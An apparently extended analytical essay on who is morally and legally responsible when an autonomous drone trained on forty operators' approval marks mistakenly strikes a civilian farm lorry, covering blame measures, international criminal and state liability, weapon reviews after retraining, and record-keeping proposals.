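| Operator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Operator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers to the two questions lead to a strike, although two of the three operators would hold fire. With more operators, the share who would refuse can be even larger. If 21 of 40 operators answer yes to each question, as few as two may have answered yes to both. The weapon would then make a strike that the other 38 would refuse.

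Operators 2 and 3 opposed the strike, which is a better defence than "it would have happened anyway". Yet each made a difference to it. If Operator 2 had said that the target wasn't hostile, the majority on that question would have changed and the weapon would have held fire. A different answer from Operator 3 about civilians would also have prevented the strike. A person can therefore be decisive for a strike she opposes, and can also approve of a strike that her marks didn't affect. The natural person to question is the engineer who chose to combine the answers question by question, since that was one decision by someone who could have decided otherwise.

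Training on the final verdicts would have avoided the problem, and the operators in the lorry case gave nothing else. But there is a cost. Suppose that each of three operators answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

| What the system follows | Strikes a harmless lorry in a clear area | Strikes a hostile lorry in a clear area |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each question | 9.3% | 80% |
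| Majority of final verdicts | 6.9% | 70% |

A weapon trained on the verdicts kills fewer farmers but lets more supply lorries through. An engineer who preferred the separate questions could therefore have had a military reason, though the ministry would have to decide whether that reason was good enough. The contractor could also train the weapon on the verdicts and keep the separate answers on file, so that an investigator could see why each operator had refused.

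### Putting a number on one person's contribution

Douer and Meyer wanted a way to calculate how much a person contributes when she and a machine make decisions together. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object and Z what finally happens, a strike or no strike. The person's responsibility is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's classification. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and her score is 0. If the outcome has no connection with the machine's classification, her score is 1. Suppose the machine recommends a strike half of the time, and a supervisor overrules one in ten of its recommendations to strike and one in ten of its recommendations not to. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits out of 1, so her score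 is 47 per cent, which is much higher than most people would guess.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, while a human decides whether to engage. One object in five was a real target. They rated the human and the machine by how well each could tell the two kinds of object apart. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human, the human's score under the formula fell below 20 per cent, and when the machine was more than three times as good, the score was close to zero, even though the human made the final decision on every engagement. A sensible person learns to rely on a better machine, so Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human "in the loop" can be futile.

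In one exception, the score rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the machine was three times as good but the human's standard for firing was more than ten times stricter or looser than the machine's. A supervisor who cares much more about civilians than the machine's designers did would therefore keep a larger share of the decision.

In the lorry case nobody reviews the drone's choices, so the score for human involvement during the patrol is 0. Everything inside the model counts as the machine's contribution, including whatever the forty operators taught it. One could extend the measure to each operator by asking how uncertain the model's decision remains once we know everyone else's marks. Douer and Meyer don't do this, and it would give strange results. If three operators always agreed, each would score 0 because we could predict the decision from the other two's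 marks, even though the three together had completely determined it.

The score is also a poor guide to blame. A supervisor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1. A supervisor who checks every proposal carefully and finds that the machine was right scores 0, the same as one who approves everything without looking. Douer and Meyer present the score as a measure of causal influence. It is an average over many situations, so an inquiry can't use it to establish what happened on a particular night. Their version also assumes that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has time to decide.

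They suggest that a low score could protect an operator from unfair liability. That seems reasonable if she did her job but couldn't influence the result. An inquiry would still have to check whether she had tried to.

### Whom do people blame?

How people assign blame for such a strike is a separate question from who deserves it, and it affects what armies can expect from a court martial, a newspaper or a victim's family. Oimann and Salatino (2025) review the psychological evidence, including an experiment by Kneer and Christen. Participants in Japan, Germany and the United States read a version of Sparrow's story about a war crime, in which a commander had sent either a human pilot or an autonomous weapon.

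Many participants were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, an idea philosophers often assume people would find absurd. German and American participants held the commander significantly more responsible for sending the autonomous weapon than for sending the human pilot, while Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. But in all three countries, participants held a commander who sent the machine less responsible than a human pilot who carried out the attack. When a machine replaces the pilot, people don't seem to transfer all of the pilot's blame to the commander.

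Other experiments concern how responsible people feel. Caspar and colleagues measured the sense of being the author of an action in people who gave and received orders. Such studies often measure this indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Both those who gave orders and those who obeyed them had a weaker sense of authorship than people who acted without a chain of command. In related work, people who gave orders to a robot rated themselves as more responsible than people who gave the same orders to a human.

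These findings give some support to the view that commanders can bear responsibility for what a machine does, since observers and commanders both seem to accept it. Oimann and Salatino think the view is sound in theory but have doubts about how well it would work in practice. They also say that someone doesn't have to feel responsible for us to hold them responsible, because we already hold commanders responsible for what their human subordinates do, even when the commanders don't feel responsible.

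None of these experiments, as Oimann and Salatino describe them, included people who had trained the machine. Researchers could easily add them by telling one group that a single officer had trained the drone and another that forty had, then comparing how much blame each group gave to the trainers and the commander. If the commander's share of the blame fell as the number of trainers rose, armies would have a reason unrelated to accuracy to involve more people in training.

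### Responsible together

Miller thinks that many people can be jointly responsible for an outcome. He says people act jointly when each does her part believing that together they will achieve an end that all of them have, and that none would have without the others. He describes a soldier who reports a man digging beside a road. Analysts in a drone crew study close-up images and judge that the man is planting a bomb, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. On Miller's account, they killed the man together, so each is responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. An analyst can't escape that responsibility by saying that she only looked at pictures.

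The forty training operators only looked at pictures too. Whether they share responsibility for the weapon could depend on what the army told them. If it told them that their marks would train a drone to attack supply vehicles, each knew that her 500 marks were of little use without everyone else's, and they plausibly shared the aim of producing such a weapon. On Miller's account, they would then be jointly responsible for it. If the army told them that they were taking part in a study of night-time recordings, they had no such aim, and there was no joint action of this kind.

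Their responsibility is harder to extend to the farmer's death. The drone crew aimed to kill that particular man, provided he was planting a bomb, whereas the operators had no aim concerning this lorry or this road. Miller also distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, so all forty could be jointly responsible for the weapon without any of them deserving blame for what it did.

Miller proposes that a whole institution or unit might be criminally liable for a bad outcome, even when many of its members each contributed very little. The group could include people who failed to stop or report the others, and commanders would normally be punished more heavily than their subordinates. Thompson warns that holding only the organisation responsible means either blaming all its members equally or excusing them all, although some did much more than others. He adds that punishing an organisation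 still harms its individual members. Miller's plan partly avoids this by adjusting punishment to each person's contribution. But in the lorry case that would mean working out what each set of 500 marks contributed, and neither of the measures described above could do that fairly.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal, which its defenders call a *moral gambit*, is that a person who decides to build or use an autonomous weapon should agree beforehand to take the blame if it does something unforeseen. She knows this may happen and hopes it won't. The agreement has to be voluntary, so an army can't attach it to a job title or order someone to make it. The person also has to understand the technology and the setting, so the army would have to give her the test results and tell her where the training data came from.

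For the lorry drone, an official at the ministry could take the gambit before accepting the weapon. The driver's family would then at least know whom to ask. The operators could hardly take the gambit, since they had no say in whether the army used the drone.

Defenders of the gambit would allow it only for non-lethal weapons, because otherwise the volunteer is gambling with other people's lives. They classify weapons by purpose, so a weapon meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal. An army might claim that its drone attacks vehicles rather than people. That would be a weak argument if the drone were aimed at lorries, which usually have drivers. The proposal also requires the army to reduce the risk of deaths as far as it can.

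It is also unclear what the official who volunteers to take the blame would be guilty of. If she studied the evidence, made a sensible decision and was unlucky, her promise doesn't put her at fault. She has agreed to be treated as though she were to blame, which may be useful but is more like guaranteeing someone else's debt than being guilty. Thompson makes a related complaint about officials who "take responsibility" for things they couldn't have prevented and then suffer no consequences.

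Critics of the gambit doubt that armies would punish the official who signed for the weapon. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then admitted it had been a tragic mistake, and in December announced that it would punish nobody. If nobody was punished when people had chosen the target and the press had covered the strike heavily, an official who had signed a form about a learning machine would probably have little to fear.

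Strict enforcement could do harm as well. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An official who would be blamed for every farmer killed by a drone, but not for those killed by human crews, has a similar reason to refuse a drone that would save lives. Holding her accountable for rejections as well as approvals could reduce this problem, but the deaths a rejected weapon would have prevented are hard to count and have no identifiable victims.

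Thompson prefers to make people responsible for a task. After a failure, he would have investigators separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works, then appoint named overseers to watch for such faults and correct them, or recommend corrections. If the same kind of failure happens again, everyone knows who should have prevented it. Overseers take on less than they would under the gambit. For example, an overseer whose task was to make sure someone tested each drone on local traffic would be to blame for a missing test, but not for an accident if no reasonable test would have revealed the risk.

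The investigators have to be willing to name people, though. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. A military inquiry into the farm lorry would face similar pressure to describe failures of process and leave out names.

Thompson wants overseers to be independent and to know the organisation well, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because people gain much of the useful knowledge by working inside it and having friends there. The conflict is especially sharp with a trained weapon, because the people who know most about how the forty operators' marks changed the model are the contractor's engineers, whose employer gets paid when the ministry accepts the drone.

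## Who could be held liable in law?

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would be taken to court if a "killer robot" broke the law. When Bo (2025) wrote *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, no prosecutor had yet brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

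The law can respond in two main ways. A criminal court can punish individuals, usually only if they had a guilty state of mind. A state can also be responsible for what its armed forces do, normally regardless of what anyone was thinking. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) examined both kinds of responsibility in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

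### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict the commander in the lorry case, a prosecutor would need to prove an act and a state of mind. The act looks simple to prove, since the drone fired because the commander had switched it on. Similarly, according to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, when an officer activates a defensive system that malfunctions and fires into a group of civilians, the causal link is clear and the difficulty lies in the officer's state of mind. But the law professor Paola Gaeta, as Bo reports, thinks it unclear whether an attack caused by the failure of an AI system counts as the commander's act.

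Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to bring it about or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Suspecting that the drone might hit a farmer is not enough. Bo and colleagues, quoted in Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), conclude that nobody can be criminally responsible for a weapon's unpredictable behaviour, because both intent and knowledge require foresight. The standard is stricter for the war crime of attacking civilians. Bo cites a 2008 decision in which ICC judges required direct intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander meant to attack civilians.

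Other courts have accepted less. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Mere carelessness was not. For the lorry case, the results would be roughly these:

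| What the commander thinks about the drone | ICC | Courts that accept recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| It will kill farmers, and that is the aim | Guilty | Guilty |
| It will almost certainly kill farmers, which is regrettable | Disputed, because of the demand for direct intent | Guilty |
| It might well kill farmers, but the risk is worth taking | Not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustified |
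| It works properly (the commander never asked) | Not guilty | Not guilty |

How certain a civilian death is depends on how many strikes a court considers together. Suppose one in 100 of the drone's strikes kills a civilian by mistake. The chance that at least one civilian dies is about 10 per cent over a night of ten strikes and more than 99 per cent over a campaign of 500. After planning such a campaign, the commander could hardly deny knowing that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. But the same is true of anyone who orders artillery fire throughout a long war, and prosecutors normally charge people over particular attacks, so someone who used this drone for years would probably never be guilty of a war crime at the ICC.

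In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argued that recklessness would better capture what is wrong with knowingly accepting the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But she found that most cases would not meet even this standard, partly because working with such systems changes the conditions in which people think and decide. The commander in the lorry case had heard that experienced soldiers trained the drone, and may never have considered that it could attack a farmer. A rule that punishes only conscious risk-taking also gives commanders a reason not to ask about the risks. Heller's partial answer is that a commander who had already seen the weapon act unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance.

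The commander might also be liable for failing to stop an attack. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians. It raises the question of whether it matters if the operator didn't notice the risk, or foresaw it and let the attack go on. Bo expects failures of supervision to become the main cause of such attacks. In the lorry case, nobody was watching, so nobody had a chance to intervene. But if news of the harvest had arrived an hour into the patrol and the commander had ignored it, a court could judge that failure to act, which is more definite than the decision to activate the weapon.

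### The people who trained the drone

An operator who pressed "approve" 500 times without looking was careless, but carelessness isn't enough for a war crime. Heller points out that an honest mistake protects a soldier even if it was grossly negligent, as when he attacks an ambulance because he thinks it is a tank. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient might decide differently if the operator knew what her approvals were for and realised that people could die. A national court martial could perhaps punish her for neglecting her duty, but the charge would concern the approvals and not the death.

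Now suppose that she approved strikes on obviously civilian vehicles, hoping that the drone would copy her. She has the guilty mind that the law requires, but it is hard to say which crime she committed. Complicity means helping someone else to commit a crime, and she had nobody to help, because the commander knew nothing of her plan and committed no crime, and a drone can't commit one. The Rome Statute also covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. This fits her better, but ICC judges have required the accused to control the crime, and she supplied 2.5 per cent of the training data.

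Proving her intention would also be difficult. Heller thinks that someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime will almost certainly leave a trace in its system. That is plausible if the trace is an order or a line of code. The training record shows that she approved certain strikes, but it would look the same if she had sincerely misread the recordings.

The delay between training and attack adds to these problems. An act is a war crime only if it is connected with an armed conflict, and the army may have run the training in peacetime, before anyone knew there would be a war. Several other people, from the contractor's engineers to the commander, made free decisions between her marks and the driver's death. Courts often have to decide whether decisions like these break the chain of causation. Bo expects the answer to depend on what the developer or user could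 foresee, and warns that with some AI methods a test of causation may be impossible. Foresight would be easier to show for this operator, since she hoped for just such a strike, but it would be much harder to show that the drone fired because of her.

An engineer can know things about the whole model that no single operator could. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know that it confused the two, but the programmer who had tested it did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, and that involving many people can therefore make it easier to find someone guilty. The equivalent in the lorry case would be an engineer who noticed that the armed lorries in the recordings were always parked by a road at night, and said nothing.

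Heller's conclusion seems too quick, because if the officer is innocent, it isn't clear whose crime the programmer assisted. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and the programmer's purpose was presumably to finish the contract. The ICTY convicted accomplices who merely knew they were helping, but even they had helped someone commit a crime.

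Some lawyers would make the people who test and buy weapons liable in their own right. Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, describes Geoff Corn's idea of "acquisition accountability". Testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and failed to reduce the risk when they could have. This could apply to an official who accepted the drone without a local test. It would hold her to a stricter standard than a soldier who shoots the wrong person, but that seems defensible if she had months to decide instead of the soldier's few seconds.

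### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be liable for crimes in which they took no part. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, they are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because the "should have known" standard doesn't require actual knowledge, this is one of the few rules under which someone can be convicted for carelessness.

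The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply between a commander and a drone. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree on this, whether they support autonomous weapons or oppose them. A weapon can't commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. A prosecutor would have to find a human subordinate who had committed a crime, and in the original case nobody had.

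Suppose one operator had deliberately approved unlawful strikes, and a court was willing to call that a war crime. The commander who used the drone had no authority over her because she served in a different brigade, but her own brigade commander did. In 2006 the ICTY held in the Naser Orić case that a prosecutor needn't identify the guilty subordinates by name, as long as they belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. So the brigade commander could be liable even if nobody could tell which of the forty was guilty, provided there had been warning signs. The standard is more lenient for civilian superiors, such as the contractor's managers, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

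Heller thinks this leaves only one gap in command responsibility that is specific to autonomous weapons. It occurs when someone is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the group they belong to is outside any chain of command. He expects such cases to be extremely rare, but training on approvals could make them more common. If the contractor had bought its approvals from anonymous online workers instead of asking a brigade, a malicious worker might be impossible to identify and have no real superior.

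*Command Responsibility* (2021), by the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, uses the doctrine as a model for control. Commanders don't control every shot, so Miller defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders must be able to understand the weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least where and when it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. His example is an anti-tank weapon that misidentifies civilian vehicles slightly more often than people do. A commander could still use it far from towns and at times with little civilian traffic, with roadblocks to keep civilians out, while helicopter crews cover the towns.

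Such restrictions might have saved the driver in the lorry case. But an investigator could learn that the predicted approval for his lorry was 73 per cent without learning why. Major Miller thinks that if armies can't explain a weapon's unexpected actions, they may have to limit its use severely or give it up.

He also argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. After that, commanders must have it investigated and prevent a repetition, or risk criminal liability. This rule works well for a bomb with a faulty guidance unit, but with a trained model it is less clear what counts as the same error. If a drone hits a farm lorry in May and a school bus in June, the commander might call the second error a new problem, while a prosecutor might say that the drone had twice failed to recognise a civilian vehicle. The rule is also harder to apply when many copies of a drone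 are in use. If fifty commanders activate identical drones on the same night, all fifty drones could make the same mistake before any commander has been warned.

Major Miller's three requirements give designers a clearer standard than most definitions of control, but they are less useful as a basis for punishment. He says a commander may be criminally liable for failing to prevent the weapon's inappropriate use of force, but doesn't explain whose crime that would be. Jenks also questions whether traditional command responsibility would be fair, since other people have built their own tolerance for risk into the weapon before the commander receives it. In the lorry case, they did this by choosing the firing threshold.

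An army can act against a commander without proving a crime. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after her ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep. He argues that delegating a task never delegates responsibility for it, and that any accountability gap results from an institution's choices, not from the technology. Removing the drone's commander would be quick and might encourage others to ask more questions, but it would do little to hold the contractor or the ministry accountable.

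### Is the gap special to autonomous weapons?

A criminal court would probably acquit everyone in the original lorry case. Heller, who teaches law in Copenhagen and advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that such responsibility gaps will occur. But he argues that they are no reason to ban autonomous weapons, because the law excuses human soldiers for the same mistakes. A bombardier is not guilty if the wind unexpectedly carries his bombs into a civilian area, and neither is a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral because he honestly mistakes them for Taliban fighters. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He would judge autonomous weapons by whether they make more of these unpunishable mistakes than soldiers do.

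Bo agrees that the gap already exists but doesn't think we should accept it as inevitable. She asks whether people use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. She quotes Hathaway and Khan's description of how everyone involved in a strike can pass on the blame. The person who estimated the casualties feels the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, and the commander believes the information was good. AI adds people and steps to this process.

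Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors. Most military AI works with people, so the two kinds of error are hard to separate, and there are few statistics on how often soldiers get targets wrong. She worries that courts will blame whoever is nearest, as happened in some aviation cases, where responsibility stayed with the pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

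Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defends the comparison but doesn't return to the accountability gap. Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and would require the state to show this. He accepts that data and labels can make AI biased, but thinks soldiers are biased too and harder to correct. A weapon can also train on far more situations than a soldier can, and no exercise can expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death.

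Training on approvals weakens this argument somewhat, because it teaches the drone human judgement, including any stereotypes the operators hold. The training still avoids some of the worst influences, such as panic, because the operators weren't under fire when they marked the recordings.

Heller seems right about current law, which excuses an honest mistake whether a person fires a rifle or activates a drone. Bo is more persuasive on whether the law should change. A soldier's mistake may depend on what he saw in a few seconds, and often nobody could have prevented it. The drone's error was in the model long before the strike, and the army, the contractor and the ministry could each have tested for it. A legal system could reasonably excuse the soldier and expect more of those organizations.

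### The state and "war torts"

The strike is much easier to connect to the state. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so nobody has to decide whether the operators, the ministry or the commander was most at fault. The contractor's staff are not soldiers, but that hardly matters because the commander who used the drone was acting for the state. Pacholska (2022) grants that some military AI may cause conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility, and also approaches the problem through the state in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*.

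However, the state must also have broken a rule. Major Miller thinks that if a precision-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the army has probably not violated IHL, since it reasonably relied on the technology. A state could make the same argument about a well-tested drone. In the lorry case its defence would be weaker, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the army could have tested the drone on local traffic.

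Even a good claim might not help the driver's family. Claims under international law normally belong to states, so the family would depend on its own government to pursue one, perhaps against a much stronger country. If his own country's army killed him, no other government would normally bring a claim for him. Jenks notes that the law of armed conflict gives victims no remedy for lawful collateral damage.

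Crootof (2016) argued in *War torts* that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable. She reached the same conclusion whether the weapon was compared to an ordinary tool or to a rogue soldier. But tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, can apply even when nobody has committed a crime. Crootof therefore proposed holding states responsible for "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL. Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, proposed that states also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful acts.

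If the drone had passed every reasonable test, the family might get nothing under the first version, because the army had arguably violated no rule. Under the second, the state would have to pay even then, because its weapon killed a civilian, and nobody would need to work out whose marks had led to the death. The ministry would also have a financial reason to prefer a drone that kills fewer farmers. But states would have to agree to the second version.

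### When does retraining make a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before anyone is hurt, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A weapon can pass this review even if it sometimes attacks civilians by mistake. Major Miller writes that such errors make the weapon inherently indiscriminate only if they are so frequent that commanders couldn't direct it at a military target under any conditions. But reviewers can restrict its use. The ministry in the lorry case could have approved the drone only for regions like the one where the operators worked. If someone then relied on that approval elsewhere without thinking about the context, Filler would blame that person rather than the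 machine.

Suppose that after the strike the contractor collects 2,000 new marks on farm vehicles and retrains the model. The drone looks the same and has the same task, but its model is no longer the one the ministry reviewed. The protocol doesn't define when a change makes a weapon new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons that an army has modified, and the CCW's December 2025 text mentions modifications that significantly affect targeting.

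The amount of new data is a poor guide to whether a change is significant. Imagine that the ministry tests both models on the same 1,200 harmless scenes:

| Harmless scenes | Strikes by the old model | Strikes by the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 parked lorries | 12 | 1 |
| 300 tractors with trailers | 2 | 9 |
| 600 other vehicles | 6 | 6 |

The total falls from 20 to 16, so the retraining has helped overall. But the drone now attacks tractors more than four times as often, which a reviewer who looked only at the total would miss. Lowering the firing threshold from 80 to 70 per cent requires no new marks and could change the drone's behaviour even more. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever the drone starts to attack things it used to spare, unless retraining on the old marks from another random start would make at least as large a difference.

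This rule wouldn't work for a weapon that keeps learning in use. Jenks describes one that uses radar images to add to its own list of targets while it loiters, and an enemy's ruses might teach it the wrong thing. Reviewers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they could only examine how it learns and the limits it must stay within.

Gaeta, whom Bo quotes, suggests that individuals who seriously violate the duty to review a weapon could be criminally responsible. That would give the ministry's staff a personal reason to check a retrained drone. But the protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so the driver's family might never learn whether the ministry had reviewed the drone.

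## What would make training answerable?

In the lorry case, nobody had to write down what the drone should attack, test the drone in the commander's region or ask the operators for their reasons. An army could require all of this before it fields a trained weapon, without waiting for a treaty or a change in criminal law. Particular people would then have duties, and an inquiry could check whether they had carried them out.

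### A targeting policy that an officer signs

The 20,000 marks show what the operators approved, but the army never wrote down what it wanted. A tester at the ministry can therefore compare the drone's behaviour only with more marks of the same kind. One remedy is for a named officer to write and sign a targeting policy, and for the ministry to accept the drone only if it follows that policy.

If an officer could write a complete policy, a programmer could turn it into a rule and nobody would need to train the drone. But the policy doesn't have to settle every case. It can list the conditions under which the drone must hold fire and leave the model to choose among the remaining vehicles. Testers could then check each condition with a pair of scenes that differ in one respect:

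| Clause in the policy | Pair of test scenes | The drone must hold fire when |
|---|---|---|
| Being parked by a road at night is never enough for a strike | The same parked lorry, with and without a mounted gun | There is no gun |
| Something visible must show a military use | The same lorry, with ammunition crates in view and with its load covered | The load is covered |
| No strike near an unarmed person | The same armed lorry, alone and with a farm worker beside it | The worker is there |

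The first pair would expose a model that had learned to respond to a lorry's position instead of its gun. Unlike a volunteer under the moral gambit, the officer answers only for the clauses she wrote. The official who runs the tests answers for whether they cover those clauses.

But she can include only the dangers she thinks of. The drone could pass every test and still choose badly among the vehicles it is allowed to attack, because only the operators' marks guide that choice.

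### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that the commander make many of the decisions about a mission beforehand and sign them as an *advance control directive*. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. She asks whether a commander can similarly sign an instruction now and be responsible for what a machine does under it later.

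For the lorry drone, her procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The commander's staff gather information about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather, and build a simulation of the road.
2. The commander works through scenarios in the simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They speed up a long, uneventful patrol so that people stay alert. For a weapon that reacts in milliseconds, they would slow the simulation down.
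3. They decide what the drone may and may not do in each scenario, and what should trigger each action.
4. They send the drone its orders in simulation, check that it processes them correctly, and adjust the limits.
5. The commander signs the directive. More senior officers need to understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
6. On patrol, the drone compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within them and keeps a record for the commander.
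7. The staff use that record to improve the next directive.

Devitt suggests nine headings for the document. They include the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, assurances about the terrain and weather, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. One heading separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The drone's choice between two parked lorries fits neither category well, because it came from the operators' marks. A directive for a preference-trained weapon would need another heading for who trained it and on what.

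Under this arrangement, the commander answers for the mission only if they had adequate information when they signed. Devitt points out that misleading a patient can undermine a medical directive, and she thinks a commander who was given partial information to suit somebody's agenda would likewise not be morally responsible. If the contractor concealed that all its recordings came from one region, the signature would do very little to establish the commander's responsibility.

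Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly. She replies that an army can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind. But conditions on the road can still change. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers them. An army could make each directive expire after a night or two, which would at least force someone to check whether conditions had changed, for example because the harvest had begun.

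### Rules and records for training operators

A training operator who thinks she is doing data entry has little reason to treat each mark as a decision about force. An army could choose only operators who know IHL and have recent experience of similar traffic. Before they start, an officer could tell them that their marks will train a weapon, what it will attack, how the contractor will combine their answers, and who may question them later.

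*What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, another part of the UK training tool that compares autonomous weapons with dogs, recommends that project teams settle whose consent they need and who is responsible for obtaining it, and adds that they may need to renew consent over time. This general advice applies well to the operators. Someone who agreed to train a drone to attack supply vehicles has not agreed to train one that attacks people, so the contractor should ask her again before reusing her marks.

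Consent means little if soldiers can't refuse. But if the army lets them decline without penalty, those who remain may be keener to strike than the brigade as a whole. The officer who selects the operators would have to answer for that choice. The operators would answer for marking honestly and carefully, but not for every strike the drone later makes.

The contractor should keep each answer as the operator gave it, including "can't tell", along with the time she took, the instructions she had and any reason she gave. Suppose all forty operators mark one scene, and 31 approve while nine refuse. If the contractor trains on the majority answer and keeps only that, the nine refusals are lost from the record. A better rule would require an official to review any scene with at least five refusals. The nine may have recognised a harvest trailer, and the official would have to justify overruling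 them.

Current American rules require less than this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The guidance covers programmers who use AI to write code. Even if it applied to the drone, the required record would identify the set of 20,000 marks but not who had refused a strike or why.

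Who has to give reasons also matters. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 to get anti-drone equipment to troops faster. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. That may prevent needless delay, but the same rule would distort training marks, because a tired operator could save time by approving if only refusals needed an explanation. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both approvals and refusals would avoid this.

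### Which marks led to the strike?

With good records, an investigator could try to find out which marks influenced the drone's decision. *Data attribution* methods estimate how a model's output would have changed without a particular training example. The direct way is to remove the example and retrain, but doing this for each of the 20,000 marks would take 20,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, popularised a cheaper approximation:

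change in prediction if a mark is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇L

Here *n* is the number of marks. ∇L measures how strongly the mark pulls on the model's parameters, H measures how firmly the whole training set holds them in place, and ∇f measures how much the prediction for the farm lorry depends on them.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the model treats 100 training scenes as exactly like the farm lorry, and operators approved 73 of them. The predicted approval is 73 per cent. Removing one approval would lower it to 72/99, or 72.7 per cent, while removing one refusal would raise it to 73/99, or 73.7 per cent. The investigator would have to remove eleven approvals to bring it below the firing threshold of 70 per cent, and any eleven of the 73 would have the same effect.

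All 73 approvals have the same influence, although one operator may have correctly identified ammunition and another may have pressed the button without looking. Fault depends on what each operator saw, knew and had a duty to do, which the calculation leaves out. Each refusal has more influence than each approval, but the refusals made the strike less likely.

Attribution also covers only the marks that exist. If the driver died because nobody had included scenes of unarmed lorries parked at night, no mark accounts for the omission, so the investigator should question whoever chose the scenes.

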